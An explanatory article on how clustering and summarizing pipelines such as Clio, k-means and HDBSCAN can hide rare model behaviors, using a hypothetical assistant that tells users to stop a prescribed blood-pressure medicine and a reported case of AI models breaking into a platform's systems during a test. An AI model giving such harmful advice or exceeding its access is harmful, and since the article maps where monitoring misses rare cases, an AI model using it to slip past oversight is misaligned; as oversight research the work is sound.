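# How clustering and summarizing model outputs can hide rare behaviors

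## What happens when a large set of model outputs is clustered and summarized?

Companies and researchers who study language models often have far more outputs to inspect than people can read. An output is anything a model produced, such as a reply, a tool call (an instruction the model issues to another program) or a whole session. A transcript is the full record of one conversation, or of one run by an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. To inspect outputs in bulk, researchers commonly have a model summarize each one, use an algorithm to group the summaries by similarity, have a model describe each group, and then read the descriptions.

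The running example here is an invented collection of 100,000 transcripts from an AI assistant. In 20 of them, the assistant tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The prevalence of a behavior is the share of outputs in a stated population that show it, so the prevalence here is 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. A description of the collection that ignored those 20 transcripts would still be right about the other 99.98%.

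The 20 can still matter more than the other 99,980, because one user who follows the advice may end up in hospital. In *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark for methods that reproduce rare model behaviors, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that a single occurrence can cause harm, citing the OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Rare behaviors also happen many times when a model is heavily used. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant from December 2025, estimated that the severe forms of user disempowerment it tracked occur in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the paper estimated, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort a user's view of reality.

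### One transcript through the pipeline

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs a pipeline that clusters and summarizes model outputs. It introduced the pipeline in its post *Clio* (2024) and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in enough detail to trace a single transcript through them. A rare behavior can be lost at five points: the transcript containing it may never be sampled, the transcript's summary may omit the behavior, the algorithm may group the transcript with unlike ones, the group may be too small to keep, or the group's description may leave the behavior out.

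In one of the 20 transcripts, a user asks for a week of low-salt meals and mentions a blood-pressure tablet. The assistant writes a good meal plan and adds that the tablet is no longer necessary on this diet.

**Sampling.** The transcript first has to enter the sample, because no later step can recover a case the sample missed. Its chances depend on the sampling method. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations directly and sometimes sampled single model replies, keeping the conversation around each. The second method favors long conversations, so it will overrepresent the bad advice if that advice tends to come late in long conversations.

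A model then summarizes the transcript by answering a fixed question about it. In Clio, an open-ended answer is at most two sentences long, and one standard question is about the user's overall request. Here a correct answer would be that the user wanted a week of low-salt meals. That answer leaves out the harmful remark, because the remark was in the assistant's reply and the question was about the user's request.

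**Embedding.** Next, an embedding model converts the summary into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in Clio). Texts that the model treats as similar get embeddings that are close together. The model receives only the summary, not the transcript, so this case's embedding is close to those of the other meal plans.

**Clustering.** An algorithm then groups outputs with close embeddings into clusters. Clio uses *k*-means, which assigns every output to exactly one cluster, and the analyst sets the number of clusters. The transcript is grouped with the meal plans. If the other 19 users asked about marathon training, poor sleep or travel with a chronic illness, their transcripts are put in other clusters, and no cluster consists of the bad advice. Even ordinary conversations don't always fit in a single cluster. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use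 Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. After clustering, a pipeline may also drop clusters with too few outputs or users, or merge them into others, usually to protect privacy, so even if the 20 transcripts did form a cluster, it could be removed or absorbed into a larger one.

**Labeling.** A model gives each cluster a label consisting of a name and a short description. Clio's labeling model reads a random sample of 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 more from just outside it. Clio instructs the model to choose a name that fits most of the summaries, not only one or two. If a cluster of 1,000 meal-plan transcripts contains one bad case, there is a 5% chance that its summary is among the 50 sampled from the cluster. Even then, a model that follows its instructions will leave the bad case out of the name.

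Thousands of clusters have too many labels to read at once, so a model groups the labels under broader ones, then groups those under still broader ones. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model, and another asked for concepts that exist for our knowledge but not in metaphysical reality. Both conversations ended up under the top-level label "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

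The researcher starts from labels like this one and works down. The conversations contain about 2,000 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the cluster labels, based on Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate for a run on 100,000 conversations, the size of the running example. They assume about 100 million tokens of conversation. The pipeline reduces these to 10 million tokens of summaries, 50,000 tokens of labels for 1,000 clusters, and 600 tokens for the levels above, at a total cost of $48.81.

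### What aggregation does well

This compression works well for common patterns. Anthropic found that, across one million conversations, web and mobile app development made up over 10% of use, education more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%, which nobody could have established by reading the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also tested the pipeline on 19,476 synthetic transcripts with 20 known topics. It recovered the right topic for 94% of them, against 5% for random guessing. But the topics averaged about 970 transcripts each, so the result supports confidence in the large categories and gives no evidence about a behavior with 20 cases in 100,000.

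Aggregation can also reveal misconduct that reading conversations one at a time would miss. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff found coordinated abuse after investigating the accounts, and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw the model into sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues add that several of these schemes used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed.

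Clio found these schemes because they recurred across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only such recurring patterns, so it would miss an isolated case of misuse, however serious the consequences.

### The odds of meeting a case

The simplest alternative is to read a random sample of transcripts. If the behavior's prevalence is *p* and the researcher reads *n* transcripts, the expected number of cases is *n* × *p*. In the running example, the expected number for 500 transcripts is 500 × 1/5,000 = 0.1.

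A single random transcript is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The researcher's chance of finding at least one case is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Here that is 1 − 0.9998^500, or about 10%, so about nine in ten researchers who each read 500 transcripts would find no cases.

In the literature, "rare" refers to very different prevalences, so the chance of at least one case also varies. The table gives this chance, with the expected number of cases in brackets.

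| Transcripts read | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 1 in 5,000 | Prevalence 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | over 99.9% (10) | 9.5% (0.1) | 0.5% (0.005) |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% (100) | 63% (1) | 4.9% (0.05) |
| 15,000 | over 99.9% (300) | 95% (3) | 14% (0.15) |

For a collection of 100,000, the formula slightly underestimates the chance of finding a case, because a researcher does not draw the same transcript twice. The researcher would still need to read about 13,900 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 cases. The figures also assume that the reader recognizes a case on sight. For a pipeline that begins with a random sample of the same size, these probabilities are upper limits, since its later steps can lose cases but cannot add any.

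Tests before release miss rare behaviors because of the same arithmetic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a behavior occurs in 1 in 5,000 responses, a test of 1,000 queries has an 18% chance of showing it at least once, while a billion queries would produce about 200,000 cases. To get around 500 examples of behaviors as rare as 1 in 100,000, Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts. This was feasible only because the model was small, the responses were short and a text pattern was enough to identify each behavior.

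### Rare among what?

So far "rare" has meant a small share of outputs, but it can also mean that few users or few runs account for the behavior. The 20 transcripts might come from 20 people, or from one person who kept returning to the same subject. Suppose the collection covers 50,000 users, and a researcher picks 500 of them at random and reads all their transcripts. The chance of finding at least one affected user is about 18% if there are 20 of them but 1% if there is only one, although the number of bad transcripts is the same. The same issue arises with agent runs, since a single run can contain hundreds of actions. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), the paper on a tool for comparing groups of agent actions, cautions that a misbehavior confined to one run may form no visible cluster.

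A third possibility is that few contexts trigger the behavior. Jones and colleagues distinguish this from the first sense using the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled output for a given query shows the behavior. An overall prevalence of 1 in 5,000 could come from a model in which every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 5,000, or from one in which one query in 5,000 always triggers the behavior and the rest never do.

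A random sample with one output per query cannot distinguish these models, but a test that repeats its queries can. Suppose a developer samples 50 outputs for each of 100 queries. The expected number of cases among the 5,000 outputs is one for either model. If every query carries the same risk, the developer has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. If only a few queries trigger the behavior, the chance is 2%, because at least one of the 100 queries must be a trigger (and if one is, all 50 of its outputs will show the behavior). Repeated sampling is therefore a poor substitute for a wide range of queries when the trigger is unknown.

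Real models lie between the two. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, often below 1%, and that much of the risk frequently comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. For *n* queries with unequal probabilities, the chance of at least one case is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of query *i* and ∏ multiplies the terms for all *n* queries. This reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal.

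The distinction probably matters for clustering too. When a behavior is triggered by one context, such as questions about a particular drug, the outputs that show it share a subject and may well end up in the same cluster. A behavior that can occur anywhere will be spread across all the subjects people ask the model about, as in the meal-plan case.

### Unusual outputs are mostly harmless

Most of the strangest outputs are harmless, so a researcher needs to do more than look for strange outputs. The smaller clusters that Anthropic found in Claude conversations included dream interpretation, crossword hints and requests to count the letter r in "strawberry". Zhong and colleagues similarly point out that an action pattern that sets one agent's model apart may only be a different way of debugging code.

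Recall is the share of true cases that a method finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are true cases. If a method selects the 1,000 most unusual of the 100,000 transcripts and catches all 20 bad ones, its recall is 100% and its precision is 2%, so a person must read 980 harmless transcripts along with the 20. This is still far better than random selection, since 1,000 random transcripts would contain 0.2 bad ones on average. If the method caught only five of the 20, its recall would fall to 25% and its precision to 0.5%, and the reader would have no way of knowing that it had missed 15.

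Harmful outputs can look ordinary. The transcript with the blood-pressure tablet is a competent meal plan with one harmful sentence, and its summary reads like hundreds of others. A method that ranks those summaries by strangeness would be unlikely to put it near the top.

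## Why do clustering algorithms absorb or discard small groups?

A clustering algorithm can lose the 20 harmful transcripts even if every earlier step goes well. Suppose all 20 summaries mention that the assistant told a user to stop taking a medicine, so their embeddings lie close together. Two algorithms common in these pipelines can still fail to give them their own cluster. *k*-means, which Clio uses, tends to absorb a small group into a larger cluster. HDBSCAN has a minimum cluster size, and a smaller group either ends up in no cluster or stays inside a bigger one.

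### How *k*-means places its centers

*k*-means first places *k* starting centers, one per cluster, for example on randomly chosen outputs. It then assigns every output to the nearest center and moves each center to the mean of its outputs. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

*J* = Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of output *i* and *c*ᵢ is the center of its cluster, so *J* is the sum of the squared distances from all outputs to their centers. Neither step can increase *J*, so the procedure always stops, though not always at the best arrangement. Each output contributes one term to the sum, so twenty outputs among 100,000 have little effect on where the centers go unless they lie very far from everything else.

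### When does a small group earn its own center?

Suppose one *k*-means center is left to place. It can represent the small group, or it can split the bulk of ordinary outputs in two. The better choice is whichever reduces the objective *J* more.

Take a group of *m* outputs whose mean lies at distance *d* from the mean of *N* others. If they all share a center, it sits at the overall mean, which is *Nd*/(*m* + *N*) from the small group's mean and *md*/(*m* + *N*) from the mean of the bulk. Giving each group its own center removes those two offsets, which saves

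*m* · (*Nd*/(*m* + *N*))² + *N* · (*md*/(*m* + *N*))² = *mN*/(*m* + *N*) · *d*².

When *N* is much larger than *m*, this is close to *m* · *d*², so the saving grows with the size of the small group but barely with the size of the bulk.

Now suppose the bulk follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along its widest direction. A cut through the middle produces two halves, each with a mean about 0.8σ from the old center (exactly σ√(2/π)). The saving is 2*N*σ²/π, or about 0.64*N*σ², which does grow with the bulk. Isolating the small group is the better use of the center only if

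*d* > σ · √(2(*m* + *N*)/(π*m*)).

A group of 20 transcripts must be about 56σ from the other 99,980 for *k*-means to place a spare center on it instead of using that center to split the larger group. The required distance falls quickly once *k*-means has divided the larger group into smaller clusters, because the spare center could then split only one of them.

| Clusters in the bulk | Outputs in each | Distance at which 20 outputs earn a center |
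|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100,000 | 56σ |
| 10 | 10,000 | 18σ |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.7σ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.0σ |

In each row, σ is the spread within one cluster. It shrinks as the clusters get smaller (cutting a normal distribution through the middle reduces the spread in that direction by 40%), so the actual distance falls faster than the figures in the table.

The calculation assumes that the 20 outputs lie near a single bulk cluster and that splitting a different cluster wouldn't reduce the total squared distance more. It also measures σ along one direction, while embeddings vary in many. If a cluster were equally wide in 100 directions, an ordinary output would lie about 10σ from its center, since the squared distances add up. Twenty outputs bunched together at 5.7σ could then get their own center because they differ from the rest in the same way, even though each is closer to the middle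 of the cluster than most ordinary outputs.

### Why the centers drift toward the majority

*k*-means may not reach the arrangement with the lower sum. If one center starts exactly on the 20 transcripts and the other at the center of the bulk, 5.7σ away, the boundary between the two clusters is halfway, at 2.85σ. About 220 ordinary outputs lie beyond it, and they join the 20 and pull that cluster's center in to about 3.4σ. The boundary moves inward too, so the cluster grows to about 4,700 ordinary outputs on the next round and about 15,800 on the one after. Eventually the two centers split the bulk roughly in half, and the 20 belong to one of the halves.

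*Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition from sound and video, describes a "uniform effect" in which *k*-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, and the centers of minority clusters gradually move into the area occupied by the majority. The paper credits this observation to Xiong and colleagues (2006).

A group that is farther away can keep a center of its own. At 10σ the boundary would be 5σ out, where we would expect no ordinary outputs in a collection of this size. But a center has to start in the group, and if the algorithm places 100 starting centers on random outputs, the chance that at least one lands among the 20 is 2%. With 1,000 centers it is 18%. A common starting method, *k*-means++, improves the odds for remote groups. It picks each new center from the outputs, with probability proportional to an output's squared distance from the nearest existing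 center, so an output three times as far away as a typical one is nine times as likely to be picked next.

Experiments on less extreme imbalances show the same tendency. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) uses a flat data set with one large and two small groups. When set to find three clusters, the correct number, *k*-means did not recover the groups. When set to find six, it found both small groups but split the large one into four. In a simulation in *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026), with only 200 points in three clusters, *k*-means made fewer errors as the cluster sizes became more equal, but never recovered the clusters consistently.

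Giving small clusters more weight to preserve them also increases the influence of outliers, which makes the clustering sensitive to noise, according to *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024). Two *k*-means programs may also treat outputs far from the rest differently, depending on details of their implementation. *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) compares two rules for reviving clusters during training, one based on how many points a cluster has and one that takes distance into account. On one data set with 4,096 clusters, the distance rule reduced the average error of the worst-fitting 0.1% of points by a factor of nearly six, while the balance of cluster sizes hardly changed. On census data, the two rules gave almost the same result.

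The simplest remedy is to use more clusters, but at 30 seconds per label, 1,000 labels take more than eight hours to read, and most of the extra clusters subdivide familiar topics. Maarten Grootendorst, who developed the text-clustering library BERTopic, acknowledges that hundreds of topics may be too many to explore and suggests merging the most similar pairs. Merging could put the small groups back into large ones. For example, a cluster about stopping blood-pressure tablets would be a natural candidate for merging with a much larger one about blood pressure.

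### How HDBSCAN decides what counts as a cluster

HDBSCAN looks for regions where outputs are dense and labels any output it doesn't assign to a cluster as noise. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) recommends density-based methods for exploring unfamiliar data partly because *k*-means assigns every output to a cluster, including noise.

The algorithm starts by estimating how crowded the surroundings of each output are. The core distance of an output is the distance to its *s*-th nearest neighbor, where the analyst sets *s* through a parameter called min_samples. HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance *d*(*a*, *b*) between two outputs with their mutual reachability distance:

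max{core(*a*), core(*b*), *d*(*a*, *b*)}

Two outputs that are 0.1 apart, with core distances of 0.3 and 0.5, have a mutual reachability distance of 0.5. This measure therefore places outputs in sparse regions farther from everything else, while outputs in dense regions keep their ordinary distances.

Next, HDBSCAN links every pair of outputs whose mutual reachability distance is below some threshold. At a high threshold, all the outputs form one group. As the threshold falls, links break and groups split, and HDBSCAN records these splits as a tree. Most splits are trivial, separating one or two outputs from thousands.

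HDBSCAN uses the minimum cluster size to simplify this tree. At each split, it checks whether both parts reach the minimum. If they do, it records two new clusters. If only one does, that part continues as the old cluster, and the outputs in the smaller part "fall out" of it. McInnes and Healy call this second case a "spurious split". The simplified tree is called the condensed tree. By contrast, *Lumbermark* (2026) explains that in the predecessor algorithm DBSCAN\*, only outputs left entirely on their own become noise.

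HDBSCAN still has to choose clusters from the condensed tree, and it can't choose both a cluster and one of that cluster's descendants. It works with λ, which is 1 divided by distance, so a higher λ means a denser region. The stability of a cluster is

Σₚ (λₚ − λ_birth),

where λ_birth is the value at which the cluster appeared and λₚ is the value at which output *p* left it. Starting from the smallest clusters, the algorithm compares the total stability of the children with that of their parent. It keeps the children if their total is higher and the parent otherwise.

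### What happens to a group below the minimum

Suppose the minimum cluster size is 25 and our 20 transcripts break away from a larger cluster at a distance of 0.4 (λ = 2.5). Because 20 is less than 25, HDBSCAN treats them as outputs falling out of that cluster. Whether it then absorbs them into a cluster or discards them as noise depends on which clusters it selects.

If HDBSCAN selects the cluster that the 20 transcripts fell out of, they keep that cluster's label. According to the documentation of hdbscan, a widely used Python implementation, each member also receives a membership strength, which is its λₚ value scaled to lie between zero and one. If the 20 transcripts left at λ = 2.5 and the densest members stay until λ = 10, the transcripts have a strength of 2.5/10 = 0.25. If HDBSCAN instead selects smaller clusters that formed after the 20 transcripts had left, the transcripts belong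 to no selected cluster and become noise points.

Under the rule in hdbscan's documentation, points in a small group can be labelled as noise or merged back into the larger cluster. Published accounts often describe only one of these outcomes. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) describes the lost points as noise, while *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), an astronomy paper, describes the smaller part as merging back into the "mother cluster".

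In either case, HDBSCAN doesn't record that the 20 outputs belonged together. It gives all of them the λ value of the split, as it would for 20 unrelated outputs that dropped out at the same distance. A researcher therefore can't use the membership strengths to tell 20 nearly identical outputs from 20 unrelated ones.

### A group above the minimum can disappear too

With a minimum cluster size of 15, the 20 transcripts would qualify as a cluster, but HDBSCAN would keep them separate only if the child clusters' total stability exceeded the parent's. For example, a parent cluster of 1,000 outputs might appear at λ = 2 and split at λ = 3 into the 20 and the other 980. If all 1,000 stay until the split, the parent's stability is 1,000 × (3 − 2) = 1,000. The 980 stay together until λ = 3.5 on average, which gives 980 × 0.5 = 490. The 20 are much more tightly packed and last until λ = 20, which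 gives 20 × 17 = 340. The children's total is 830, so HDBSCAN keeps the parent, and the 20 don't get their own cluster. If they had lasted until λ = 30, the total would have been 1,030, and HDBSCAN would have kept them separate. A small group can therefore survive if its members are close enough to duplicates.

Membership strength doesn't reveal the absorbed group in this example. The 20 stayed in the parent cluster until it split, at its highest λ, so they count as full members.

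A group well above the minimum cluster size can still merge with another. Machine Learning Mastery's tutorial *Clustering Unstructured Text with LLM Embeddings and HDBSCAN* clusters 150 posts from newsgroups about space, medicine and cars, with a minimum cluster size of 8. It finds two clusters, of 101 and 49 posts, and no noise points. The printed examples from the larger cluster include posts on both space and medicine. The tutorial describes the absence of noise as a hint that the posts separate easily by topic, but a reader who saw only the two clusters would not learn that there were three topics.

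The min_samples setting alone can keep HDBSCAN from finding a small group. Suppose the 20 transcripts lie within 0.05 of one another and at least 0.4 from everything else. With min_samples at 10, their core distances are at most 0.05, and the group stands out as dense. With min_samples at 50, each transcript's 50th neighbor is outside the group, so every core distance is at least 0.4. HDBSCAN then treats the 20 transcripts as at least 0.4 apart, and they no longer stand out as a dense group.

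An analyst can trigger this without noticing, because min_samples defaults to the minimum cluster size. The hdbscan documentation shows the effect on images of handwritten digits. Raising the minimum cluster size from 15 to 60 left only two clusters and a lot of noise. Setting min_samples back to 15 while keeping the minimum cluster size at 60 restored most of the structure, but some of the smaller clusters were still missing.

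### What tools do with noise points

If the 20 transcripts become noise points, a researcher can still find them if the tool keeps the noise and someone reads it, but often nobody does. BERTopic, which uses HDBSCAN by default, puts noise points in a topic numbered −1, and its quick-start guide advises users that they should typically ignore that topic. In the guide's example, the topic contains 4,630 newsgroup posts, about a quarter of the collection.

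Discarding the noise points may be a waste. Suppose a quarter of our 100,000 transcripts were labeled as noise, including all 20 harmful ones. Harmful transcripts would then be four times as common in the noise (20 in 25,000) as in the whole collection. A researcher who read 500 random noise points would have a 33% chance of finding at least one, compared with 10% for 500 random transcripts from the whole collection. Ranking the noise points by outlier score might improve the odds further. But if the 20 had been absorbed into clusters instead, the researcher would find none of them among the noise points.

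Other tools show the user how many items fit no cluster. Datadog's *Patterns*, a commercial service that summarizes, embeds and clusters the traffic of applications built on language models, puts these items in an Outliers group and counts them as unclassified. But it caps a run at 10,000 spans (single operations) or 5,000 traces (whole requests), and samples at random if there are more. If each of our transcripts were one trace, we would expect the sample to include only one of the 20, which could not form a cluster at any minimum cluster size.

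A tool can also move noise points into clusters after clustering. BERTopic has a function that does this in one of four ways. One assigns each noise point to the topic whose average embedding is most similar to its own. The others use HDBSCAN's membership probabilities, a comparison of words, or an estimate of the mix of topics in the text. The analyst can set a threshold below which a text stays in the noise. If the threshold is zero, any positive similarity to a topic is enough to move the text. The 20 transcripts might then be spread across topics such as diet, exercise and sleep, where each would be one text among hundreds.

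This raises the share of texts with a topic, which helps someone who needs complete categories, but someone looking for rare behaviors loses the one group where the unusual texts had collected. Choosing *k*-means from the start has a similar effect because it forces every point into a cluster, which makes the clusters likely to contain noise, according to BERTopic's *Clustering* documentation.

### Would a smaller minimum solve the problem?

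The usual defaults for minimum cluster size, 5 in hdbscan's *API Reference* and 10 in BERTopic, are already low enough to allow a cluster of 20, so lowering the minimum may not help a group of that size.

However, analysts have reasons to raise these minimums. BERTopic's documentation recommends between 5 and 60 topics for one of its maps and suggests setting the minimum size high enough to stay in that range. Its example uses a minimum of 36, which would exclude our group. Researchers also sometimes set the minimum as a share of the data. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, tried minimums from 0.25% to 12%. For 100,000 transcripts, even the lowest of these would be 250 transcripts.

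Lowering the minimum group size lets in more groups that arose by chance. If 100,000 outputs fell at random into 20,000 equally likely small regions of the embedding space, each region would hold five on average, but some would hold many more. A high minimum, however, will miss a real behavior in some collections, because a behavior that averages 20 cases per 100,000 transcripts will sometimes produce fewer. The table compares these two errors, using the Poisson distribution for both counts.

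| Minimum cluster size | Regions that reach it by chance | Probability that the real behavior falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 640 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 4 or 5 | 10% |
| 20 | fewer than 0.01 | 47% |
| 30 | practically none | 98% |

This table can't show the best minimum for HDBSCAN on real data, because HDBSCAN doesn't divide the space into fixed regions and the density of real data varies. But the example shows how sharply the number of accidental groups can rise. At a minimum of 10, the real group would be one of about 640, and a researcher would have to read labels or transcripts from hundreds of meaningless clusters to find it. Real collections also contain many genuine but harmless small groups, such as repeated crossword hints.

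Whether HDBSCAN keeps a small group also depends on how it selects clusters. For users who get one big cluster and want finer structure, hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends leaf selection, which takes the smallest clusters at the ends of the condensed tree without comparing stabilities. This would keep the 20 transcripts as a separate cluster in the example where their parent was selected instead. But the *SigMA* paper cautions that leaf clusters aren't guaranteed to be stable and are highly susceptible to random fluctuations in density. Small minimums can also produce many tiny leaf clusters and leave most points as noise, according to *Cluster selection strategies* in the documentation for fast-plscan, a related clustering tool. The brain-recording study avoided such fragments by setting a distance below which HDBSCAN could not split clusters further.

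Results can change between runs even with the same settings. Before clustering, BERTopic reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions with UMAP, which involves randomness. According to BERTopic's documentation, the topics may therefore differ from run to run. A cluster that appears in only one run could be an accident or a real group near the limit of what the algorithm can detect. Reading its members is a better test than rerunning the algorithm, since a group of 20 takes little time to read.

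Language models can also do the clustering themselves. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes a method in which several models read random samples of a collection and propose categories, which other models merge, check and revise. On seven public benchmarks, it beat the strongest earlier method by 47% on average. It avoids the geometry of *k*-means and HDBSCAN but brings back the problem of sampling. The method begins with six or seven proposers, each reading several hundred short texts or a few dozen long ones. If seven proposers each read 300 different transcripts, the 2,100 transcripts would contain an average of 0.42 of our 20 cases. The method can also finish once its categories cover more than 85% of a fresh sample and meet its other checks, so thousands of transcripts in a collection of 100,000 could remain without a category.

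The benchmark scores are a poor measure of such losses. Löwe and Silcock use the adjusted Rand index, which measures whether a method puts the same pairs of texts together as the reference labels do. A collection of 100,000 texts has nearly five billion pairs. A method that absorbed our 20 transcripts into a cluster of 1,000 would get only about 20,000 of them wrong, so its score would barely change.

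## What do minimum group sizes remove?

Even if an algorithm gives the 20 harmful transcripts their own cluster, a researcher may never see it, because some pipelines withhold or merge clusters with too few outputs or users. This reporting threshold is applied after clustering, unlike HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size, which limits the groups the algorithm can find in the first place. Anthropic described how its thresholds work for Clio in 2024 and for Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

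### Why Clio withholds small clusters

Clio keeps a cluster only if it has at least a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of unique accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't give either number, so the minimums in the calculations below are only illustrations. The account minimum is necessary because a cluster of 500 conversations could all come from one person, and its label would then describe that person.

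A label can expose people without naming anyone. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a small group or a specific organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. If our 20 users all took a drug for the same rare disease, a label that mentioned the disease might let a relative or colleague guess who one of them was. The acceptable group size also depends on the subject. Anthropic is much less worried about someone narrowing a cluster to 20 real people if the cluster is about swimming than if it is about ending a relationship. This can make harmful behavior harder to find, because it often involves health, crime or personal crises, where the case for a high minimum is strongest.

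Minimum group sizes are one of Clio's four privacy protections. Clio also instructs the models that write summaries and labels to omit private details, and another model checks the labels. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a model judged that about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster labels. Clustering and relabeling both happen between the summary and cluster label stages, so the test doesn't show how much privacy the minimum sizes add by themselves.

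### How Anthropic Insights treats small clusters

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies for Insights: one at Stanford, one at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each run covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that this makes errors hard to catch.

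Insights drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, but Anthropic says it also merges some of them, so a released cluster may combine distinct activities. If it drops the cluster of 20, the researcher receives nothing about the behavior. If it merges the 20 with 60 conversations about remembering to take tablets, the researcher receives a cluster of 80 that a model might reasonably label "manage medication". The bad advice could still appear in the label, since Anthropic warns that labels tend to emphasize a cluster's most concerning conversations.

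Some cases may not count toward the right cluster, because Insights assigns each conversation to a single cluster, even if it spans several topics. Overall, 10% of conversations span several topics, but the share could be much higher among our 20, where the advice about medicine often comes up in a conversation about something else. If half of the 20 went to clusters about meals or exercise, only ten would be left to meet the minimum.

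Anthropic's staff also reviewed every open-ended cluster before release. They shared most clusters that described misuse but withheld descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards. Across the three studies, they altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations. These clusters had already met the size minimums, so a behavior common enough to meet them can still be missing from the public data.

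### The chance of reaching the minimum

Suppose the bad advice has a prevalence of 1 in 5,000 across all of an assistant's traffic, and a researcher draws 100,000 conversations at random. The number of cases again roughly follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 20. If λ is the expected number of cases, the chance of getting at least *t* of them is

P(*X* ≥ *t*) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!, summing over *k* from 0 to *t* − 1.

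If a sample contains an average of 20 cases of the behavior (λ = 20), it will meet a minimum group size of 20 only about 53% of the time. Nearly half of the researchers who ran this study would therefore get no cluster for the behavior, even if sampling, summarizing and clustering all worked perfectly.

Differences in wording make this worse. Anthropic cautions that one topic can split across several clusters when Claude describes the same behavior in different ways. For example, Claude might summarize one case as stopping a tablet, another as replacing medicine with diet, a third as doubting a doctor's advice, and a fourth as managing blood pressure naturally. If the cases divide evenly among four clusters like these, each has an expected count of five, and the chance that any of them reaches 20 is about 1 in 700,000.

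The table gives the chance that at least one cluster reaches the minimum, assuming that the clusters contain only these cases.

| Conversations sampled | Expected cases | Clusters | Minimum 10 | Minimum 20 | Minimum 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 1 | 99.5% | 53% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 4 | 12% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 250,000 | 50 | 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
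| 250,000 | 50 | 4 | 99.8% | 12% | under 0.1% |

A larger sample helps a lot if the cases stay together. With 250,000 conversations, the size of an Insights run, a single cluster would almost always pass a minimum of 30. But if the same cases were split evenly into four clusters, the chance that any of them would pass a minimum of 20 is only 12%. The largest cluster would have a better chance if the split were uneven. Merging could also reunite the four clusters, if Insights merged them with one another and not with clusters about ordinary medical questions.

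A cluster could also reach the minimum size because it groups the rare cases with ordinary conversations. The researcher would then see the cluster, but its label might describe only the ordinary conversations.

### Higher minimums after a privacy test

Anthropic plans to raise the user minimums "substantially" in future studies. Before releasing the clusters from the pilot, it gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They didn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's label kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't consider this a privacy violation, since the project had many unrelated users, but it wants to make such links less likely.

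We can estimate how a minimum group size affects rare behaviors by calculating how common a behavior must be to have a 95% chance of reaching that minimum. This assumes that every case comes from a different user and that all the cases form one cluster.

| Minimum number of users | Expected cases needed | Prevalence needed in a run of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 50 | 62 | 1 in 4,000 |
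| 100 | 117 | 1 in 2,100 |

The lower end of the range for severe disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?* is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a run of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases. They would have an 87% chance of reaching a minimum group size of 20 and almost no chance of reaching a minimum of 100.

### Many conversations, few accounts

Now suppose all 20 cases come from three accounts. If the pipeline withholds clusters with fewer than ten accounts, it will always withhold this one. Sampling more conversations might turn up 200 cases, but they would still come from three accounts.

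An account minimum could hide some of the most serious cases. Three people whom the assistant told every day for a month to stay off their medicine might be in more danger than 20 people it told once. They also have the strongest claim to privacy, since a detailed label for such a small group could almost describe one person. Lowering the conversation minimum would not reveal their case, and lowering the account minimum to three would remove much of the privacy protection it provides.

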